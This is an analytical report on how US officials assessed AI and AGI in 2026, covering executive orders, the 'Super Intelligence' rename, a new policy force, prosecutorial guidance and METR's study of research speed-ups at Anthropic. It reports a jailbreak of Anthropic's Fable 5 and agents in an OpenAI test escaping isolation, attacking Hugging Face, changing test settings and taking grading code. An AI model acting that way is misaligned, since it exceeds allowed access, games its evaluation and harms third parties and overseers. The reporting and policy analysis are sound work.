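Most of the June 2 order is about computer security. Trump gave agencies 30 days to better defend military and civilian systems and to form the clearinghouse for software flaws. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3, which contains the early-access terms, gave officials 60 days to set up the classified hacking test and the voluntary framework. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is good enough at hacking to be covered. If it is, they may let the government examine it for up to 30 days. They may also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

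The Federal Register text measures the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. For Mythos, the release to partners came two months before the public got any access.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies. Two months later, companies were still confused about which models the government would review, according to Gold.

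No camp got everything it wanted.

| Disputed point | Result on June 2 | Who got their way |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have an order | Trump signed one | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross |
| Licensing of models | No license or permit | Sacks and Ryan Baasch |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Sacks, over officials who wanted a mandate |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days, cut from 90 | Sacks and the AI companies |
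| Models covered | Only those with advanced hacking ability | Sacks |
| Who decides which models are covered | The National Security Agency's director | The security agencies, over Commerce |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury leads | Bessent |
| Testing center under the DNI | Not in the order | Commerce, for the time being |

Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, was Sacks's main ally still inside the White House. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, which relied on unnamed sources, is the main source crediting Sacks, and it may give him too much credit. The draft that Trump refused to sign in May was already voluntary, so Sacks cannot have made the order voluntary by stopping it. His clear gain between May 21 and June 2 was 60 days. Still, it is remarkable that a part-time adviser could stop a presidential order with a phone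 call after the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary had agreed on it.

### Change of course or light touch

Observers disagreed about how much the administration had changed. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described the White House as preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that Trump was reviving a Biden policy his own officials had mocked. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for stronger AI rules, called the change "a fundamental shift" in how the government saw its role.

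By contrast, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* concluded after the signing that the people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible had won, and that Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's approach. The order required nothing of companies. The main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. In his opening sentence, Trump credited America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Technology executives had also shown that they could delay a presidential order until it was more to their liking.

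CSIS also criticized the order for giving Wiles, a political strategist, a role in deciding which models to cover. This criticism is weaker than the rest, because the head of the National Security Agency makes the decision and officials only consult Wiles, through the National Cyber Director.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The talk of a change of course dates from early May, when officials were discussing a formal review. By the time of the skeptical account in June, they had settled for a voluntary one. CSIS was right about the text of the order, because a company that ignored it entirely would break no law.

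Within ten days, though, the administration acted much more forcefully. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. The next day, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then barred the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreigner without permission.

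The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. By ten that night it had taken both models offline for everyone. They stayed offline for more than two weeks before the company gradually restored access, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

Anthropic said that other available models could do what the jailbreak allowed, and that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. But officials said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had dismissed the problem and failed to "honor" the June order. They were also angry that Mythos had reached a foreign company with suspected ties to China. The National Security Agency had wanted export controls even before Fable came out.

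The order was voluntary, yet officials accused a company of failing to honor it. Trump had promised only that section 3 would not create a license. Commerce's power over exports came from elsewhere, and ten days later Lutnick used it to impose something very like a license. A lawyer at the research group LawAI thought the directive was "on very shaky legal ground". But while the directive lasted, the order's voluntary status meant little to the company, which had lost its best products overnight.

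The CSIS analysis is therefore right about the order but gives an incomplete account of the administration. Officials who saw no danger would not have forced an American company to withdraw its leading models. The officials may also have been retaliating against Anthropic, since much of the anger was about the company's manner. But dislike of Anthropic cannot explain why, around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to give its newest model only to government-approved partners.

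### What belief had changed

Bessent came closer to giving a date than any other official. In a Wall Street Journal interview published on April 24, he expected it to be "a year, maybe 18 months" before AI defines our lives, according to the extract in climateerinvest's *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026). Only the time span is in his own words, and the rest is the interviewer's summary. Counted from the interview, that is between April and October 2027.

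Bessent's forecast was striking for a Treasury secretary, but it was about how AI would be used, not when AGI would arrive. He imagined small businesses run by a few employees and a set of AI agents, and whole categories of work costing a fraction of what they do now. That could happen with systems well short of AGI, and an economist might reasonably doubt that it could happen so quickly even with AGI. Two months later, he told the Economic Club of New York that the greatest risk from AI was China overtaking the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*.

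Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, explained his thinking more fully in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), an interview from early May. He said the cyber risk "is here now" and that future models might be very good at things related to biological or nuclear threats, so the government had to be able to test for many kinds of danger as models improved. He gave no dates. Asked whether AI would raise unemployment, he said he was not a labor economist but was optimistic, because Americans had created new industries after every earlier disruption. He defined winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption". He could have said nearly all of this in July 2025, except for the remarks on cyber risk.

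Officials changed their minds about the danger of individual models, a narrower question than AGI. In 2025 several of them treated warnings about dangerous models as a sales pitch or a route to regulation. By May 2026 most of them accepted that a private company could produce, at a few months' notice, a model that threatened banks and hospitals, and that the next one might be dangerous in some other field. Vance had already voiced the same fear about cybersecurity a year earlier.

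It is less clear whether officials should also have changed their AGI dates. In August 2025 Sacks had argued that AI needed a person to direct it and check its work at every stage. A model that could find flaws and build an attack from them on its own was direct evidence against that claim, and anyone who had doubted AGI for Sacks's reason ought to have become less doubtful. But hacking suits AI unusually well, because a model can try thousands of attacks and get a clear signal as soon as one works. Drafting a merger agreement or running a school provides no such signal, so a jump in hacking ability is weaker evidence that AI will soon do those jobs.

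## "Super Intelligence" becomes official language, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. By early October, President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", ordered the government to rename the technology "Super Intelligence", and chosen his intelligence chief to lead a group coordinating policy on it. White House advisers had said a year earlier that AGI was overhyped, but the president was now telling the country that AI was bigger than they had imagined. The new name did not commit him to any date for AGI.

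### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

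The alarm over Mythos that spring was about what criminals or foreign governments might do with a capable model. At Hugging Face the danger came from the agents themselves, inside a leading American company, so keeping the model away from bad actors would not have helped. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had covered that danger.

The incident is better evidence about whether people can control AI than about when AGI will arrive. A system can break into a website without outdoing the best humans at everything, and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. But the break-in weakened one reason for calm, the belief that a model does only what a person directs it to do.

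Officials responded partly through law enforcement. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had escaped their testing environments. METR is an odd target because it had published the fullest independent account of the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An official could support either action without a view on when AGI will arrive.

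### From "hoax" to a new name

Trump's "hoax" post came in September. The same month, Vice President Vance rejected calls to slow AI development and dismissed fears of "Skynet", the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Both men denied a danger, but not that AI was advancing quickly. David Sacks had denied both in August 2025, citing slow progress as evidence that the "doomers" were wrong. By September 2026, Trump was presenting AI's power as a reason for pride.

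Trump tried out the new name at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted, and 65 percent chose "super intelligence". The order mentions no other consultation. Before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a technical term with a different meaning.

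On September 29 Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. He signed the order hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The lunch suggests that he didn't consider every fear about AI a hoax, so the post probably overstated his view.

### What the order asserts

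The title of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) sounds like an announcement that superintelligence has arrived. The opening passage, which Giella (2026) quotes at length in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, encourages that reading. It says today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Trump adds that, as their abilities grow, they increasingly amount to "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

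But the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that can, for goals set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Congress adopted the definition in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and it includes spam filters and software that recommends films. The order says AI increasingly represents a new era of "Super Intelligence" and not merely AI, but under its own definition the two terms mean the same thing.

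The order therefore renames a field without claiming that superintelligence in the usual sense exists or is near. It sets no level of ability that a system must reach and gives no date. Its opening says that AI is improving rapidly and already extends what people can do in science and medicine, which someone could accept whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2060.

Trump probably doesn't think AI is ordinary, and his choice of "super" may reflect that. But he said he chose the word because of how the old one sounded, and he offered his followers "superior" as an alternative. Neither suggests that he was trying to report a technical milestone.

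Three meanings of nearly the same phrase are now in use in Washington.

| Who uses it | What it covers | Is a spam filter included? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and AI companies ("superintelligence") | AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work | No |
| The September order ("Super Intelligence" or "SI") | Everything that federal law defines as AI | Yes |
| Representative Ted Lieu ("SI") | A frontier language model that has reached superintelligence or is close to it | No |

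Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on December 1 that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. If his colleagues follow him, a committee chair and a cabinet secretary could use "SI" at the same hearing to mean different things.

The new name applies to agencies' letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc notes that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the change otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. Trump later called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but his agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that described a supply chain program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's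 governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

The confusion makes it harder to work out what officials believe. Before September, a mention of superintelligence in a federal report was a sign that somebody in government was thinking about machines more capable than people, but now the writer may only be following the style guide. An agency that wants to study superintelligence in the original sense also has to explain that it means the original sense.

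The order's instruction to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, could have more effect than the name. He had until November 28 to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in law. If the new definition depended on ability rather than repeating the old one, officials would have to decide which systems qualified, and so take a position on how close AI is to human performance.

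### The accord

Six of the executives who came to the White House that day also signed a one-page pledge to the administration, the Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk. The accord is separate from the executive order, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), but Trump posted the signature page together with the order, which made the two look like one document.

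Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Both had joined the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in July 2023, so they can't object to such promises in principle. Without their signatures, the promises don't cover two of the largest cloud computing businesses, through which many other companies use AI.

The signers in effect agreed to police themselves. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), describes the accord as voluntary, and Stan notes that it has no penalties and no timeline.

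Officials could still put pressure on a signer by other means. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face such a case. Ferguson attended the signing. A company deciding whether to keep its promises would also have reason to consider that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models offline in June.

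The promise may also become more formal. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well because he led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and the commission supervises the organization through which American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves.

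That system works because it is backed by law. A broker who deals with the public must belong to the organization, which can fine or expel members, and the commission can overrule its decisions. Without such a law, an AI standards body could only ask companies to join. Microsoft and Amazon have already shown how a large company might respond.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social and made Clayton its chair. The vice chairs are Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

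Trump told the group to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. He wrote that many people consider the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". The group is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, now Stephen Miller.

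The Force has 120 days to report, which means around February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. The instruction doesn't require the group to estimate when AGI will arrive, but it would be hard to write a useful plan for AI without some assumption about how capable AI will be in two or three years.

Stan points out that the Force has no budget and no authority in law. It can't give orders to companies or overrule other agencies. Its leaders do have powers of their own. Ferguson can investigate companies, Michael helps decide what technology the Pentagon develops, Kupor influences how agencies hire technical staff, and Clayton directs what the intelligence agencies collect. If the four agree, they can do a good deal without a new law. If they don't, the president or his chief of staff will have to settle the dispute, as in the fight over the June order.

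The four may well disagree. Ferguson is investigating two of the companies that the Force is supposed to work with. Michael thought the draft of the June order was too weak, while Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had lobbied against a patchwork of state AI laws. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests frontier models. In the spring, the security agencies had wanted a larger role, and they have one now that Clayton is chair.

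Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute, soon proposed priorities for the Force, including industry self-regulation, the security of open-weight models and talks with China. The last two suit the problem better than a purely American accord does, because none of the six signatories controls the open models that Chinese companies release, and the best of those were only months behind.

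### Prosecutors treat AI as an ordinary product

On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for companies that build or use AI, in coordination with its own Super Intelligence Task Force. The department had created the task force a month earlier to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI and to act as its main link to the White House Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Giella mistakenly credits the guidance to Clayton's group, which has a similar name.

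*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo that cites the September accord but "creates no new legal obligations". Prosecutors will ask what a company's AI was authorized to do, how managers learned about incidents and what tools they used to reduce risk. They may credit a serious compliance program even if it failed to prevent a crime. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a program works.

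According to one passage relevant to events like the break-in at Hugging Face, unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors would look for people who took part willfully or deliberately avoided finding out. Under that standard, if 700 agents attacked another firm, nobody would have committed a crime as long as managers had neither intended the attack nor deliberately ignored the danger. California is suing on a different basis, claiming that OpenAI should have foreseen what happened.

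The prosecutors' approach is reasonable for most businesses. A bank whose software makes an unexpected error should not face criminal charges for it. The approach is less convincing for a developer whose agents have already escaped once, because each incident makes the next easier to foresee. The memo also explains that the law treats AI no differently from any other product, and the prosecutors had found no need for new rules two months after the president proclaimed a new era.

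### Clayton's case for being first

Clayton has argued that the greater risk for the United States is not being first. Sullivan, Buchanan and the commission that called for an AGI "Manhattan Project" held versions of this view before him. Clayton's job gives it more weight, because he oversees the agencies that watch China's progress and leads the group that recommends what to do about it.

The argument compares two dangers. Moving fast makes a serious accident more likely, and moving slowly makes it more likely that China gets there first. Suppose that a slower pace would cut the chance of a catastrophic accident by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 20. Clayton would then be right to prefer speed unless the accident were more than four times as bad as coming second. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

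The example shows how someone can take accidents seriously and still want to race. If China took the lead, Beijing's hackers could find security flaws in American hospitals and banks before the owners do. A slowdown in the United States would not stop Chinese developers, and American officials have far more influence over American companies than over foreign ones.

There are several reasons to doubt Clayton's argument. The harm from losing control of a very capable system might be permanent and might fall on every country, which could easily make it more than four times as bad as coming second. The Hugging Face agents were American, so being ahead did not protect anyone from them. The leading country also meets each new danger first and can't learn from others' mistakes. And if Chinese officials reason as Clayton does, each side will use the other's haste to justify its own, and both will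 accept more risk than either would choose alone.

Some people at the companies that signed the accord also worry about keeping control of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better and better versions of itself without limits.

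The urgency of Clayton's argument depends on when AGI will arrive, even though the argument itself does not. A six-month delay for safety tests makes almost no difference if the decisive systems are 20 years away, but it is a quarter of the time left if they are two years away. An official who says the country must not slow down at all either assumes that something important will happen soon or believes that small leads add up over decades. Clayton could make his case much easier to judge by explaining which he means.

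### Vance on Skynet and inequality

In early December, Vance raised inequality as a danger of AI in a speech at Samford University in Alabama. About ten weeks earlier, he had dismissed fears of Skynet, the fictional machine that escapes its makers and attacks people. The speech need not mean he had changed his mind, because the two fears have little in common. AI could make a country much less equal while doing exactly what its owners wanted, for instance by letting a few firms earn what millions of workers used to.

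A person can consistently think the first danger is science fiction and the second is serious, and Vance's earlier remarks fit that pattern fairly well. When he spoke to Ross Douthat in May 2025, he worried about lonely teenagers and unsafe bank accounts. In April 2026 he was alarmed by what hackers could do to small-town hospitals. Both times, he was worried about harm to ordinary people from AI that somebody was using or misusing.

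He may really have changed his view of the economy. In 2025 he played down the threat to jobs and expected slow change. His focus on inequality suggests that he now expects AI to disrupt work more, though he could believe the gains will be shared unequally and still expect them to arrive slowly.

Vance's speech may also have a political explanation. His party had just lost an election in which candidates talked about AI and jobs, and a vice president thinking about his political future would notice that. His concern may still have been sincere, since politicians often learn what matters from voters, but the speech is poor evidence that he had learned anything new about the technology.

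The Skynet remark deserves more criticism than the Samford speech, because a joke about a film doesn't answer the people who worry about losing control of AI. They have long argued that a system can do damage without hating anyone, by pursuing a goal that its makers failed to contain. By September METR had published its account of hundreds of agents attacking a company that nobody had asked them to attack. METR's explanation of their behavior was bureaucratic, and the agents showed no wish to destroy humanity.

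Trump has also shifted a little. On December 4 he said of AI, "Sometimes it might be too super," and added, "We have to be a little bit careful with that." He made the remark offhand while praising the new name and attached no policy to it, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax.

### The elections and the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also finds that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups favoring safety rules did well, and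 that strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

Any such law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Congress would also have to decide what the law covers. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The executive branch now defines "Super Intelligence" so broadly that a ban using its definition would also outlaw spam filters.

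Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and committees to use subpoenas. Members may want to know when officials first learned of the Hugging Face attack, whether anyone checks that companies are keeping the accord, and why the FTC is investigating the group that examined the break-in. They will also be able to ask about the Force's report, which is due about a month after the new Congress meets.

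Trump's choice of Clayton makes it easier for Congress to ask those questions. Presidents of both parties have maintained that their close White House advisers don't have to testify, which protected czars like Sacks. All four leaders of the Force hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and people in such posts routinely testify. The DNI normally presents the intelligence agencies' assessment of threats to the country at a congressional hearing each year. A member could use that hearing to ask Clayton when he expects AI to surpass the best human experts, and whether any agency has put its own answer in writing.

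## What governments have formally assessed, and what information they had

The last public forecast of AGI by a US government body appears to date from October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for President Obama by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, endorsed what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The report added that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Officials including Sullivan and Bessent have since given personal estimates of how soon AI will transform the world.

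### The annual threat assessments

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), prepares the annual threat assessment with all the intelligence agencies. Tulsi Gabbard, who was DNI in March 2026, told the House Intelligence Committee that she was presenting the agencies' assessments, not her personal views (Gabbard 2026, *Opening Statement As Delivered*).

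ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) discusses AI mainly as part of the threat from China. Analysts judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They use that phrase for a probability of about 95 percent or more, which here applies only to the strategy's existence. They gave no probability that the strategy would succeed, and they did not predict what AI would be able to do in 2030.

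A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own section, ahead of those on military, space and cyber threats. The analysts called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that armies had already used it in recent wars to help choose targets. They thought it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the analysts had left out disinformation, although the previous year's edition had described how China might use AI to produce it.

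The AI sections of the two assessments give no date for AGI. The simplest explanation is that both cover threats "primarily during the next year", so an analyst who expected AGI in 2029 had no need to mention it. But the analysts looked further ahead on other subjects. In the 2026 edition, they predicted that the number of missiles able to strike the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On quantum computing, they wrote that the timeframe was "unclear" and listed the obstacles, and they could have done the same for AGI.

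American intelligence agencies may have lacked an agreed view on AGI, or thought it was outside their job because they study foreign threats and most of the leading AI developers are American. So their analysts may know more about a lab in Beijing than about one in San Francisco, even though the San Francisco lab is more likely to reach AGI first.

The 2026 assessment also shows how quickly such assessments go out of date. The analysts used information available up to March 14, 24 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. The strongest claim about AI hacking in their AI section was that the technology could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". White House officials reportedly knew about Mythos by February, so the public assessment was a poor guide to what some officials already knew. The agencies also offer policymakers classified briefings, which may have covered much more.

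The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military was even slower. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officials released it just before Christmas 2025 and concluded in it that China had narrowed the gap with the best American language models in 2024. Congress received this formal assessment of the AI race about a year after the events it described.

### The forecasting offices

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which might have taken a longer view. It had studied the long-term military balance between the United States and its rivals since 1973. Hegseth also asked for a plan to rebuild the office to fit the department's priorities. Senator Chuck Grassley had complained for years that the office paid for outside studies and neglected the net assessments it was named for.

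In August, Gabbard announced a plan to cut her office by more than 40 percent. The plan included closing the Strategic Futures Group, the staff within the National Intelligence Council that looked furthest ahead. Every four years, the group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the next 20 years or so. Gabbard's office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda.

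These closures are easy to overinterpret. Neither Hegseth nor Gabbard gave AI as a reason, and a report published every four years would be of limited use to someone who thinks AGI could arrive in three years. But both offices were allowed to study questions that no cabinet secretary urgently needed answered, and AGI was long one of them.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that agencies watch for specific events instead of waiting for a date. They suggest officials reconsider their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI largely automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test whether a public model can complete a long project, but officials need information from inside the companies to know how much AI research is automated.

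### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress has come closer than any agency to ordering a formal assessment of AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. By December, when lawmakers published a compromise version of the annual defense bill, they had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

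Only the name became vaguer. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which became law on December 18, mentions AGI repeatedly. It is part of Public Law 119-60, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes. Congress gave the committee these tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
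- analyze forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and how they might use it
- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, including their ability to override it
- propose defenses against an adversary's use of advanced AI

The second task requires the committee to examine AGI timelines, but the committee does not have to adopt one. Congress defined AI in the section but did not define AGI. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades, so the committee could satisfy the law with almost any date.

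The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. These officials can change budgets and doctrine, which outside experts cannot, but few of them have much time to study AI. Congress also gave the committee no power to demand information from companies.

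Hegseth had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet at least every three months, so it should have met at least twice by December. The law does not require it to publish anything about those meetings. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, about a day before the Super Intelligence Force's report is due. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part but may put the rest in a classified annex. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027, before many of the dates forecasters give for AGI.

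Officials can also prepare for AGI by rehearsing a crisis, which doesn't require a forecast. Biden's White House did so in the Situation Room in 2022. RAND has since run a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, in which players act as a president's senior national security advisers during an emergency involving very advanced AI. These exercises can expose practical gaps. For example, an adviser who blames China for a cyberattack will want a different response from one who thinks an AI system acted on its own, and the government may have no quick way to find out which is right. But the designers assume that the AI already exists, so the exercises give officials no evidence about when it will be built.

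### What companies have to tell the government

In its voluntary tests of American models, CAISI looks mainly for abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models once anyone can download them. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

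Tests like these can show what a finished model does, but they are much less informative about how soon the next model will arrive or how much of the work of building it has been taken over by AI. Officials need to know both to estimate when AGI will arrive.

Since Trump revoked Biden's executive order, no general federal rule has required developers to report their training runs or internal progress. California's 2025 law goes further than any federal rule and, on paper, gives the state a stronger right to information about AI accidents than the White House has. The largest developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

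*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were also worried about how little the government disclosed about its role in model releases. Civilian and intelligence agencies seemed to be coordinating poorly. As a result, a developer may hand over an unreleased model without knowing which agency will assess it or by what standard.

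### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of how fast a leading AI developer is progressing came from METR, a nonprofit with no legal power. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, data on computing power and test results for unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

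METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

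The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. To see how much this matters, imagine an official who thought AGI was four years away at the old pace. At twice the pace it would be two years away. At 1.1 times it would be about three years and eight months, and at 2.9 times, 17 months. (This assumes that the new pace holds and that the tests measure progress toward AGI, which they may not.)

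AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary omits an important limit, which is that the finding applies to well-specified tasks. These have a clear right answer, unlike much professional work.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a method for doubling the speed of research would be valuable to any competitor. It also means that stronger evidence of a speed-up is less likely to become public.

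The hidden evidence would not have settled everything. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. But internal data still matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, using only public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included, so someone outside the company could have reasoned well from all the evidence available to them and still reached the wrong answer.

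Mowshowitz also says that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. One company's results on well-specified tasks are not enough to support that, especially when Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a few weeks earlier. METR did find no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

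*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers the impression of a much smaller speedup.

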